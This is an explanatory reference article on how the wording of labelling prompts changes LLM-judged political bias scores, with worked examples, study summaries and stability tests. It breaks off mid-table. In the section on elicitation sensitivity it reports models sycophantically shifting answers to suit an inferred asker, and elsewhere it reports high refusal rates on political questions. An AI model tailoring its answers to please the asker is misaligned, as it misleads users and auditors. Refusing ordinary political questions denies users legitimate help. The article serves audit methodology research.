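# Prompt sensitivity of LLM-based labelling in political bias audits

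## How a political bias audit uses a language model to label replies

A political bias audit tests whether a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, treats one political side more favourably than another. Auditors send the model questions about politicians, parties or policies and collect its replies. Because the replies are prose and may number in the tens of thousands, auditors often pass them to a second language model, which labels each one, for example as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The auditors then summarise these labels to report the first model's bias.

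Every result therefore depends on two language models. The *audited model* is the one whose political bias the auditor wants to measure. The *labelling model*, or labeller, assigns the labels; researchers also call it a judge, a grader or an annotator. It follows a written instruction, the *labelling prompt*, and rewording that prompt can change the labels even when the replies stay the same. Some of the reported bias may then come from the labeller, and nobody can tell how much from the final score alone.

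### From a question to a score

Take an invented case. An auditor wants to compare a model's treatment of two parties, A and B, and picks ten politicians from each as *targets*. One of them is Elena Marsh, finance minister for Party A. The auditor writes an *elicitation prompt*, the question that goes to the audited model, and keeps it neutral and identical for all twenty people: "What should I know about Elena Marsh?" The model returns this:

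> Elena Marsh has been finance minister since 2021. She cut the deficit by a third. Critics blame the cuts for the closure of eleven rural clinics, and an inquiry found that her ministry had ignored warnings about them.

The reply now goes to the labeller. If the labelling prompt is "Is this text positive, neutral or negative?", then "negative" is a reasonable label, because the reply is mostly bad news about closed clinics and ignored warnings. If the prompt is "Is the writer's attitude to Elena Marsh positive, neutral or negative?", then "neutral" is reasonable, because the writer lists one success, attributes the complaint to critics and offers no verdict. The first prompt is about the tone of a text and the second is about an attitude to a person. Both are forms of *sentiment*, which differs from *stance*, meaning whether a text supports or opposes its target.

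To calculate a score, the auditor converts negative, neutral and positive labels to –1, 0 and +1 and averages them for each party. Suppose that under the first prompt, Party A's ten replies get three positive labels, five neutral and two negative, an average of 0.1, and Party B's ten replies get four positive, five neutral and one negative, an average of 0.3. The *bias score* is the difference between the two averages, 0.2 in favour of Party B. Under the second prompt, the label on Marsh's reply changes from negative to neutral. If no other label changes, Party A's average rises to 0.2 and the bias score falls by half, to 0.1.

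In a real audit with thousands of replies, a single label has little effect on the result, but a shift in many labels can matter. If rewording the prompt raises 5% of the labels by one step for both parties, both averages rise by 0.05 and the gap between them stays the same. If it raises 5% of Party A's labels and none of Party B's, the gap changes by 0.05. Errors that affect one party's labels more than the other's are *directional errors*, and they can create an apparent bias or hide a real one even when nearly all the labels are correct.

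### Why audits moved to free text

Most earlier audits did not need a labeller because they gave the model a multiple-choice test, and a simple program could pick the answer out of the model's output. A popular choice was the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one.

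Language models often do not pick an answer on the Political Compass Test when the prompt does not require one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier works that had given language models the test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. When they removed the forcing instruction and tested ten models, three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers. The highest rate of valid answers was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. If a model takes a side only when the prompt forces a choice, its answer is weak evidence of how it responds without that instruction.

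They then replaced the multiple-choice format with requests for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. The majority answer across prompts switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. The multiple-choice result did not carry over to a task much closer to ordinary use, since people ask chatbots to help them write and seldom give them survey questions.

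A program can label a one-word answer by searching for the word "agree", but this method is not reliable for free text such as an essay. Röttger and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to label each reply as agreement, disagreement or neither.

Some researchers still avoid that step by keeping the fixed choice. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far arguments in the prompt shift a model's position on 107 contested issues. Their prompts required the model to choose position A or position B, and a text search then found the letter. This method has no labelling prompt, so the wording of one can't affect the results. But an answer that fits neither letter goes into a residual category, and Anthropic's Claude models, especially Claude Opus 4, often refused political questions, with a refusal rate of 83.3% on gun control when the prompt contained no arguments. An audit of how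 a model talks about politicians would lose most of its evidence if it kept only the letter.

### Two audits of political figures

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, combined four measures of bias. The measure that involves labelling is almost identical to the Marsh example. The targets were 290 public figures: US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and political leaders of Western countries. For each figure, Rozado gave every model 15 prompts drawn at random from a list of neutral templates, such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about" followed by the name. This produced 4,350 replies per model, and 87,000 across the study's 20 conversational models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the sentiment of each reply towards its target as –1, 0 or +1,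 and Rozado averaged the labels by the target's political side.

The conversational models tended to produce more positive text about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the replies, probably did not create the whole gap. The study included two models that had received extra training on politically slanted text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and the labels for their replies matched their intended leanings, so GPT-4o-mini was evidently responding to real differences between texts. But this comparison cannot establish which score represents no bias. If GPT-4o-mini rated text about left-of-centre figures slightly too positively, it would add a similar amount to every model's gap, making them all appear further left while leaving their ranking much the same. Such an error matters most when the gap is small, and Rozado found only a mild one in base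 models, which have not yet had the training that makes a model follow instructions.

The report does not check its sentiment labels against human ones, which would have helped here. It does validate a different measure, which compares a model's vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. On news articles from 48 outlets, that method's results correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' bias, but this supports only the vocabulary measure. Rozado published the replies and the labels, so anyone can relabel the same replies with a different prompt and see whether the gap remains.

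*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 19 models, 3,991 politically relevant people and the six official languages of the United Nations. In Stage 1, the researchers give the audited model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" (the contractor who leaked US surveillance secrets in 2013), with no hint that anyone will examine the answer for its attitude. In Stage 2, they open a new conversation with the same model, present the description as something "someone" wrote, and ask what its writer probably thinks of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They convert the ratings to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

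In this audit, each model labels its own replies. Buyl and colleagues present this as a strength because the rating captures a model's position both in the text it generates and in how it judges that text. But users see only the description, so the rating is a poor fit for measuring what they encounter. Two models could write identical paragraphs about Snowden and still receive different scores. Using one outside labeller for all 19 models would remove that problem, but it would build that labeller's leanings into every score, as in Rozado's design.

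In the preprint of *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), most models gave mostly positive ratings, but Teuken, a small European model, tended to answer "very negative". The researchers did not assume that a given score meant the same thing from every model, so they concentrated on relative differences, such as which people or causes one group of models favours most compared with another. This corrects for a model that is uniformly harsh, but not for one that is harsh only when it rates text about one side.

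The preprint also describes how the researchers chose the wording. They wrote several versions of each part of the prompt, including four ways of asking for the rating and four answer scales, which gave 288 possible combinations. In two rounds of search, they varied one part at a time, tried each version on 200 people, and kept the prompt with the fewest invalid responses. Presenting the description as somebody else's work cut refusals sharply. The search achieved its aim, as only 0.36% of the replies that had passed an earlier check of the description lacked a usable label. But a low rate of invalid responses shows only that models comply with the prompt, and they can do so every time while still giving wrong labels.

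### Elicitation sensitivity and labelling sensitivity

Researchers who warn that political bias results "depend on the prompt" may mean that the audited model's answers change when the question changes (*elicitation sensitivity*), or that the labels given to the same answers change when the labelling prompt changes (*labelling sensitivity*).

There has been strong evidence for some years that a model's answers depend on how the question is worded. Röttger and colleagues gave two models the Political Compass Test using ten nearly identical openings, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". For each model, the two openings with the most different results produced scores further apart on the compass than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the 2020 election. Free-text answers were only slightly more consistent. Across ten open-ended templates, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself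 on 13 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 10.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied the asker's stated identity while keeping the questions the same. They gave six models from five developers multiple-choice questions from three standard instruments and collected 30,990 responses. They compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 Pew Research Center survey items that most divide Americans by party. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the items. When a single sentence identified the asker as a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. A sentence identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. On the paper's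 distance measure, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this swing as sycophancy, the tendency of models to give people the answers they seem to want. They suggest that a plain survey question already implies an academic asker with left-of-centre expectations. When asked in a follow-up which option the default asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning one 75% of the time. The phrase "as a conservative Republican" may also work as an instruction to write like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that this almost certainly contributes to the effect. The models answered with a letter, so no labelling model was involved and the swing is entirely elicitation sensitivity.

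To measure labelling sensitivity, an auditor keeps the replies fixed, runs several labelling prompts over them and recomputes the score each time. Any change in the score must come from the labelling. Sensitivity to the question is harder to isolate. Changing the question while keeping the labelling prompt fixed produces new replies, and these may be harder to label than the old ones, so some labelling error can be mistaken for a change in the audited model's behaviour.

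*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tested each model's stance on 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, using seven elicitation prompts per post. Five were multiple choice. The other two asked for a reply to the post or a comment quoting it, and a single judge model, Gemma-3-27B, labelled the resulting text as support, oppose, neutral or not sure. The design guards well against elicitation sensitivity, because the researchers drop a post as a sign of unstable behaviour when the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment conflict too much. But the judge labels two of these three signals, so a wrong label can make a consistent model look inconsistent and remove the post from the analysis.

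On 35 cases that people checked, the judge correctly labelled 31 of the direct replies and 28 of the quote comments. With so few cases, the 80% accuracy on quote comments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 90%. Osman and colleagues used seven ways of asking but only one way of labelling, although they cite earlier findings that conclusions can depend on the choice of evaluator.

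The rest of this reference covers labelling sensitivity. Elicitation sensitivity is still a problem, because even an audit with flawless labels may describe only how a model answers one kind of asker.

### The vocabulary of measurement

*Accuracy* is the share of correct labels, where "correct" normally means matching labels from people. Röttger and colleagues checked their GPT-4 labeller this way. Two of them labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-4 matched the agreed human labels on 99% of Mistral's replies and 100% of GPT-3.5's.

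High accuracy is easier to reach when one label dominates. Of those 200 replies, 158 disagreed with the proposition, 32 agreed and 10 did neither, so a labeller that output "disagree" every time would have been 79% accurate. *Macro F1* reveals this failure because it scores each label separately and averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each label's score combines the share of replies given the label that should have received it with the share of replies that should have received the label and did. The labeller that always outputs "disagree" scores 0.88 for that label and zero for the other two, which gives it a macro F1 of 0.29.

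*Agreement corrected for chance* addresses the same problem when comparing two sets of labels, neither of which is treated as the truth. The two human annotators gave the same label to 195 of the 200 replies, or 97.5%. Because four in five replies fell under "disagree", much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and the corrected figure was 93.1%. A score of 1 (or 100%) means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so a labeller that always outputs "disagree" scores no better than 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of this kind in work on labelling.

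The near-perfect result for GPT-4 should not raise expectations for other audits, because the replies it labelled were easy to classify. The elicitation prompts had told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, and 95% of the replies did. A factual paragraph about a politician, written in answer to a neutral question, has no such explicit stance and is harder to label.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Label stability*, a form of reliability, means that the same texts keep the same labels when the labelling prompt is reworded or rerun. Comparison with human labels tests validity. If equivalent prompts produce conflicting labels for the same text, at least one of those labels must be wrong. Stable labels can still be wrong. For example,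 a labeller might return "negative" for the paragraph about Elena Marsh under twenty different wordings because it treats any mention of an inquiry as criticism.

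## Writing the labelling prompt

The two prompts for the paragraph about Elena Marsh differed only in whether to label the tone of the text or the writer's attitude to her. Anyone who writes a labelling prompt faces a series of such choices, and each one determines how some borderline replies are counted. Experiments give useful guidance on several of these choices. The others depend on what the audit is supposed to measure, which the auditor can't determine from an accuracy score.

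### Sentiment or stance

Political scientists have long scored texts from positive to negative and treated the scores as opinions. Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, argued that such scores capture a text's overall tone, while researchers often want its position on a particular target. Tone and position can easily differ. For example, an angry post about senators who are holding up a nominee is negative in tone but supports the nominee.

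Liu and Shi (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science*, tested whether a better prompt could make a language model distinguish sentiment from stance. They used 3,660 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whose 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court met with accusations of sexual assault. Human coders had already labelled each tweet for both sentiment and stance.

They first used a short prompt to ask the models whether each tweet's author approved of Kavanaugh's confirmation or opposed it. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-medium both had F1 scores below 60%. In one tweet, the writer attacked Democrats for embracing the allegations against Kavanaugh after turning their backs on Bill Clinton's accusers. Both models labelled it "oppose", although the writer was angry with Kavanaugh's opponents, not him.

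To improve the prompt, Liu and Shi had a language model explain why each of 80 human-labelled tweets had its label and summarise the reasons as rules. They checked the rules and added them to the prompt. Discrediting Kavanaugh's accusers now counted as approval, as did frustration at delays to his confirmation, and emotional tone mattered only if it directly influenced the stance. F1 rose to 92.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.7% for Mistral-medium.

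The sentiment prompt had the opposite fault. Its first machine-written version treated "opposition" as a sign of negative sentiment and "approval" as a sign of positive sentiment, so a labeller that followed it closely would have labelled stance. Liu and Shi found the two words by reading the prompt, and replaced them with "condemnation" and "affirmation". With the rewritten prompt, GPT-3.5's F1 rose by just over 5 points from 84%, and Mistral-medium's by 3 points from 88%. The rewrite changed more than these two words, so their share of the gains is unknown. The final version also kept "support", which is as much a stance word as "approval", as a sign of positive sentiment. A prompt with this kind of error can still produce a respectable F1 score, so somebody has to read the prompt.

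Liu and Shi also report that the correlation between the models' sentiment and stance labels fell from 0.38 to 0.14 after the rewriting, and they treat this as evidence of cleaner separation. But a lower correlation is an improvement only if it is closer to the correlation in the human labels, since people who support a nominee may well write about him more cheerfully.

Rules that work for tweets can also fail on chatbot replies. The rewritten stance prompt counts lending credibility to the allegations as opposition. That makes sense for a tweet, but a factual paragraph reporting the allegations could get the same label.

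For replies about policies, stance is usually a better label than sentiment. A gloomy essay about climate change can argue for a carbon tax, and an auditor wants to know what it argues for. Replies about people are harder to label. Factual answers seldom take a side openly, so stance labels may come out neutral almost every time and miss a model that picks flattering facts for one party. Labels for sentiment towards the target can detect that selection, but they also turn negative when the facts are bad, so an accurate paragraph about a minister convicted of fraud will look hostile.

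Researchers do not use "stance" and "sentiment" consistently. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) describe stance detection as estimating the emotive tone of a text towards a specific topic, which others would call targeted sentiment. A prompt that contains only the word "stance" or "sentiment" therefore leaves unclear what the labeller should measure. Spelling out the question in ordinary language is safer.

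### Naming the target and showing the question

A reply about one politician often mentions others. If a paragraph praises Marsh for repairing the damage done by a reckless predecessor, a labeller that hasn't been told to judge the stance on Marsh may return "negative" because of the predecessor. Griswold and colleagues compared a general sentiment prompt with stance prompts that named Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They tested the prompts on tweets from the 2020 US election, 126 of which mentioned both men. They found that language models can identify the stance on one target when a text mentions several, although models with extra training on hand-scored tweets did better.

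The prompt should also define what the target includes. In the Kavanaugh experiment the target was his confirmation, so a joke about the confirmation process could count against him even if it was friendly to the man. In an audit of politicians, the prompt should state whether criticism of a minister's party or policies counts as criticism of the minister. Naming the target may also introduce error, because the labeller may apply its own associations with that person. Auditors have to test for this separately.

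*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2.49 million requests for help with writing about political issues, fixes the target more elaborately. Its labelling prompt contains the neutral name of the issue, such as "capitalism", and a phrase for each side, "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", so the labeller does not have to work out what being in favour would mean. This especially helps with issues such as "the regulation of cryptocurrency", where a text can be positive about cryptocurrency and negative about regulating it.

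The same prompt tells the labeller what the audited model had to write about. Some context is often necessary. A reply of "Yes, on balance" has no meaning without the question, and a labeller can hardly recognise a refusal if it doesn't know what the user wanted. But the question may also influence the label. If the user requested an essay on why capitalism is good, the labeller may rate a lukewarm essay as favourable. When every elicitation prompt is neutral and the replies are full paragraphs, the name of the target is usually enough context. An auditor who is unsure can label a sample with and without the question and read the replies whose labels change.

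### How many labels

With two labels, the labeller must put every neutral text on one side. Three labels solve that problem but do not separate a wholly favourable text from one that adds a brief caveat. Röttger and colleagues wanted to make that distinction and tested how well a labeller could do it.

They collected 25.4 million replies from eight models on 212 issues, too many for people to read. Their scale runs from "1" for a text that presents only the favourable side to "5" for one that presents only the unfavourable side. A "2" or a "4" means about 90% of the text leans one way, with a small mention of the other view or a qualifying remark. A "3" covers neutral and ambivalent texts, and refusals have their own label.

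Two of the researchers first labelled 500 replies by hand. They disagreed on only 14, which a third researcher resolved. The team then ran 13 language models on the same replies under eight prompting setups, with prompts of up to 380 words, and compared the results with the human labels. The macro F1 scores for seven of the models show how much depended on the prompt:

| Labelling model | Worst of eight prompts | Best of eight prompts | Average |
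|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the best score, 0.77, and became the labeller for the whole study. With a different prompt, the same model would have scored 0.62 on the same replies. No prompt was best for every model. The prompt the team chose for Llama 3.1 70B gave Gemma 2 9B a score of 0.56, ten points below Gemma's best, so an auditor who changes the labeller should compare prompts again. The 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the best of 104 combinations using the same 500 replies that produced the score.

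Most of the errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly". When Röttger and colleagues merged those labels on each side, macro F1 rose to 0.88, and the labeller almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one. Their comparison of the models with US voters avoids the weak boundary because it counts "1" and "2" together as favourable and "4" and "5" together as unfavourable. They also report that GPT-4o-mini hedged on 77 of the 212 issues when asked for a favourable text, meaning that at least half of its replies received a "2". This result is less well supported because it depends on the distinction between "only" and "mostly".

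Five labels are still worth using, because an auditor can merge them into three later but cannot split three into five. The main bias score should use the merged labels unless the audit is about hedging.

### Neutral, mixed and refused replies

"Neutral" can describe both a text that gives dates and offices without evaluating anything and a text with two paragraphs of praise and two of criticism. Röttger and colleagues put both under "3", and both would count as 0 in a score that runs from –1 to +1. But they are quite different for a reader, and a model that gives bare facts about one party and a list of controversies and achievements about the other is treating them unequally. A separate "mixed" label lets an audit detect this.

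Mixed texts are hard to label consistently, though. Liu and Shi also labelled 3,000 campaign advertisements from the 2018 US elections as promoting a candidate, attacking one or contrasting two. F1 was about 93% for "promote", about 55% for "attack" and only about 50% for "contrast", which combines praise with criticism. Part of the problem was inconsistent human labelling. Two advertisements both criticised opponents and called for votes for someone else, but one was labelled "contrast" and the other "promote". If a prompt includes a mixed label, it has to define how much of each side a text needs to qualify.

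The IssueBench scale has a gap between "2" and "3". A "2" requires a text that is about 90% favourable, and a "3" excludes any text with a clear tendency. A reply that is 70% favourable fits neither description, so the labeller has to break one of the two rules. Such replies are common when the topic is a politician, so an auditor who borrows the scale should widen the definition of "mostly" to cover them.

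Refusals need their own label because a refusal is not a neutral description. Suppose a model gives eight positive replies about Party A's politicians, each scored 1, and refuses to discuss two others. The party's average is 0.8 if the auditor counts refusals as 0, but 1 if the auditor leaves them out. When the model refuses more often for one party, this choice alone changes the gap between the parties. It is best to report each party's refusal rate next to the bias score.

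An "unclear" label is useful for replies that the rules don't cover, but the labeller shouldn't use it for every difficult text. The auditor also shouldn't count unclear cases as "neutral". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) warn in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that forcing ambiguous texts into one category can raise agreement between labellers while making the labels less valid.

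### Definitions and decision rules

A labelling prompt can include definitions, which explain what each label means, and decision rules, which settle particular kinds of cases (e.g. "If the only criticism comes from a named opponent, label the text neutral"). Two experiments have varied such components one at a time.

*What's in a Prompt* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and Falcon-7B on labelling toxicity, sentiment, the stance of one tweet towards a rumour in another, and the framing of news headlines. It varied the prompt's length (long or short), whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it asked for a label or numerical scores. An earlier version without GPT-4o, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024), combined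 these four choices into 16 prompts and produced 362,928 labels.

In the three-model version, definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on news frames from 53% to 68% and on toxicity from 69% to 73%, but on rumour stance it stayed at about 62%. Human coders had labelled 84% of the rumour tweets as plain comments, so always answering "comment" would have been more accurate. Even if GPT-3.5 mislabelled all of the other 16%, its 38% error rate means that it also labelled at least a fifth of all tweets as taking a position or asking a question when the human coders saw only a comment. A labeller with the same tendency in a political audit would label neutral replies as partisan, and a general definition may not be enough to prevent this.

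Nakamura and colleagues studied more recent models on material closer to politics. They took 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each and labelled them by hand, deciding for every text whether it belonged to a given category, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy. They then built a prompt with six optional parts. Switching each part on or off gave 64 variants, which they ran on seven open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. A regression estimated how much each part added to the average agreement with the three human coders, on a scale from 0 to 1:

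| Part of the prompt | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| Rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases | +0.031 |
| Keywords and synonyms for the category | +0.016 |
| A role for the model to adopt | +0.013 |
| A definition of the category | about +0.006 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | about +0.006 |
| A description of the original study and its data | about +0.003 |

Rules helped most, by about three percentage points. Definitions helped only a little, partly because the study limited each one to ten words and its rules contained much of the same information. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, mostly about a text's topic, so the ranking may differ for labels of attitude.

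Average gains can hide a lot of variation in individual labels across prompts, which the study measured with *Gini impurity*. This is the probability that two prompts, each drawn at random from the 64, give a text different labels. If *p* is the share of prompts under which the text receives "yes", the probability is 2*p*(1 – *p*). It is 0 when all 64 prompts give the same label, 0.375 when 48 give "yes" and 16 give "no", and 0.5 when they split evenly. For an audit with three or more labels, the formula is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label.

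For most of the models, the unstable texts were also the ones that human coders disagreed on. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average impurity of 0.041 on texts with unanimous human labels and 0.165 on the rest. Mistral 7B was the exception, with similar instability on both. So when a capable model's label for a text changes from prompt to prompt, the labelling rules often don't cover that text, and the auditor can use it to write a better rule.

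In one of the 14 studies, more detailed instructions raised Krippendorff's alpha among three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had to decide whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. With the new instructions, several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 in agreement with the human coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so more detail helps only if the labeller can follow it.

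Some concepts are also much easier to define than others. The three coders had an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning but –0.02, no better than chance, for whether a parliamentary speech was emotive. Overall tone is closer to emotiveness, so an auditor who labels it will need more rules.

A codebook, the written instructions that researchers give to human coders, is a sensible starting point for the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts for four models and obtained 82–88% agreement with human coders. Using a codebook also gives human coders and the LLM the same instructions, which makes a later comparison between them fair.

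Long prompts need proofreading. In the published IssueBench prompt, the rule for "4" describes a mostly unfavourable text and then calls it a core example of "2", evidently because somebody copied the rule for "2" and forgot to change one digit. The labeller seldom confused the favourable and unfavourable sides, so the error probably had little effect. A similar error in a prompt with fewer other rules could reverse the labels for one side.

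### A label or a number

Numeric labels look attractive because the final bias score is a number. They can also record intensity. Griswold and colleagues had their models place each tweet on a continuous scale, which lets an analyst rank statements and compare groups in more detail.

By contrast, the experiment by Atreja and colleagues found that requests for numerical scores lowered both accuracy and compliance (the share of outputs that follow the instructions). In the three-model version, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46% to 36% on sentiment and from 70% to 53% on rumour stance. However, the scores were probabilities for each label, not measures of intensity, and the models often failed to make them add up to 1 as instructed. The finding is a strong reason to avoid that format, but a weaker reason to avoid a single score from –1 to +1.

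Word labels are still better than numeric scores for most audits. A reader can check whether a reply deserves "mostly favourable", but it is hard to justify a score of 0.4 over 0.6. The auditor can convert the labels to numbers afterwards, as Rozado did. The digits in IssueBench work like word labels because each has a written rule.

### Explanations and output format

Asking the model to explain its labels gives the auditor something to read when a label looks wrong, but it can also change the labels. When Atreja and colleagues added such a request to prompts for labelling film reviews, the share that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral rose from 20% to 54%, compared with 18% for human coders. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46% to 36%, while PaLM2's rose from 50% to 56%. The request also improved GPT-3.5's labelling of rumour stance.

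A shift towards neutral would distort an audit even if it affected both parties equally. If half of all positive labels and half of all negative labels became neutral, each party's average would halve, and so would the gap between them. The audited model would then look half as biased.

The order of label and explanation matters because a language model writes its output from beginning to end, so the label can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. An explanation that follows the label can only justify it. Atreja and colleagues discarded everything after the word "explanation" when they extracted the labels, which suggests that the label usually came first. If so, the request for an explanation would have changed the labels, rather than the reasoning that followed. Reasoning before the label is worth testing on difficult replies, but the gain of about 0.006 in the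 experiment by Nakamura and colleagues gives no reason to expect much from it. The auditor must use the same order for every reply in the audit.

The output format determines whether a program can read the labels. Liu and Shi required one word between angle brackets, and the IssueBench prompt ends with the list of permitted answers. Without a strict format, models can return labels that were not among the options. PaLM2 sometimes returned "negative" when the options were "very negative" and "somewhat negative". It also often refused to label news headlines about gun violence.

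Dropping such outputs can make a labeller look better than it is. With definitions in the prompt, PaLM2 gave a usable label for only 0.73% of the headlines, and its accuracy of 76% was measured only on those. In a political audit, the missing labels may also mostly be for replies about one side. Many model providers now let users restrict the output to a fixed list of labels. This prevents improvised labels, but the list then needs an option for replies that the labeller cannot label. Without that option, the labeller's refusal will become an arbitrary label that nobody can detect.

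### One hedged reply under four prompts

The following example is invented. Tom Hale is a minister from Party B, and the audited model describes him like this:

> Tom Hale has been transport minister since 2022. His rail programme opened four new lines on time, and passenger numbers rose by a fifth. Some economists say he neglected rural roads.

Each of these four labelling prompts is reasonable, and a labeller that follows them carefully would return three different scores:

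| Labelling prompt | Label | What decides it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tone of this text positive, neutral or negative? | Positive | "Tone of this text": most of the content is good news | +1 |
| Does the writer support Tom Hale, oppose him or take no side? | No side | "The writer": the only criticism comes from economists, and there is no verdict | 0 |
| Is this text only favourable, mostly favourable, balanced, mostly unfavourable or only unfavourable to Tom Hale? A brief remark on the other side makes it "mostly". | Mostly favourable | "A brief remark": the last sentence is one | +0.5 |
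| Is this text favourable, unfavourable or mixed towards Tom Hale? Any text with both praise and criticism is mixed. | Mixed | "Any text with both": one critical sentence is enough | 0 |

Suppose the model writes this way about all ten politicians from Party B. For the ten from Party A, it writes equally good news but leaves out the critical last sentence. Under the first prompt, every reply is positive, so the gap between the parties is 0. Under the second, no reply contains a verdict, so the gap is again 0. The third prompt gives Party A an average of 1 and Party B an average of 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Under the fourth, the gap is 1, half the range of the scale.

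All four results come from the same twenty replies and contain no labelling mistakes. They differ because some prompts count it as bias to add a caveat for only one party and others do not. An auditor who considers this bias should use the third or fourth prompt, and one who is looking for open endorsement should use the second. Auditors have to choose the prompt before labelling, since once they have seen all four gaps they can pick the one they prefer.

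## Testing whether labels survive rewording

Two careful auditors would word the same labelling prompt differently, and a stability test measures how much the labels depend on that wording. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) describes the basic method. The auditor writes several paraphrases of the prompt, labels a subset of the texts with each one, and compares the labels using a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. The test needs no human labels, so an auditor can run it before paying anyone to check accuracy.

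### Drawing a sample and rerunning the prompt

The sample should contain the same number of replies about each political side, spread evenly across the targets. With two parties of ten politicians each, a sample of 400 gives twenty replies per politician.

A sample with equal numbers of each label provides enough cases of the rare labels, but its agreement rate may differ from that of the full data, which has a different mix of labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, drew 1,000 tasks in equal numbers from each exposure level. It relabelled them under three paraphrases of the prompt, with the same model and output format, and agreement with the original labels was 84–89%. An auditor who oversamples negative replies should weight them back to their real share before reporting a figure for the whole audit.

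The next step is to run the unchanged prompt several times, because a language model can label the same text differently given identical instructions. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran fixed prompts five times on 100 texts per model. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to alpha, was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 with it at 0.7. The auditor should therefore use the lowest available temperature for both the test and the audit. Some variation will remain, especially in models that reason before they answer.

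Without these reruns, the auditor would blame the wording for changes that happen anyway. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, correct for this with an *excess flip rate*:

excess flip rate = (share of labels that change under rewording) – (share that change under an identical rerun)

One study tested models that judge whether an AI agent has complied with a written safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded and 6.8% when nothing was altered, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points.

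The subtraction fails when the labeller is very noisy, because its labels already vary so much between identical runs that rewording can add little further disagreement. In *JudgeSense*, an 880-item benchmark for testing the stability of LLM judges, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) do not interpret a result when agreement between identical runs is below 0.90. In a pilot, a wrong setting had lowered that agreement to 0.864 and hidden the entire effect of rewording. They chose the 0.90 threshold themselves and also report the results without it. If agreement between reruns falls below the threshold, an auditor should correct the settings or change the labeller before testing paraphrases.

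### Rewording the prompt

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tried several kinds of rewording that are meant to preserve meaning, including restructured clauses, verbs turned into nouns, and synonyms. Applied to the prompt about Elena Marsh, they might look like this:

| Change | Labelling prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Decide whether the writer's attitude to Elena Marsh is positive, neutral or negative. |
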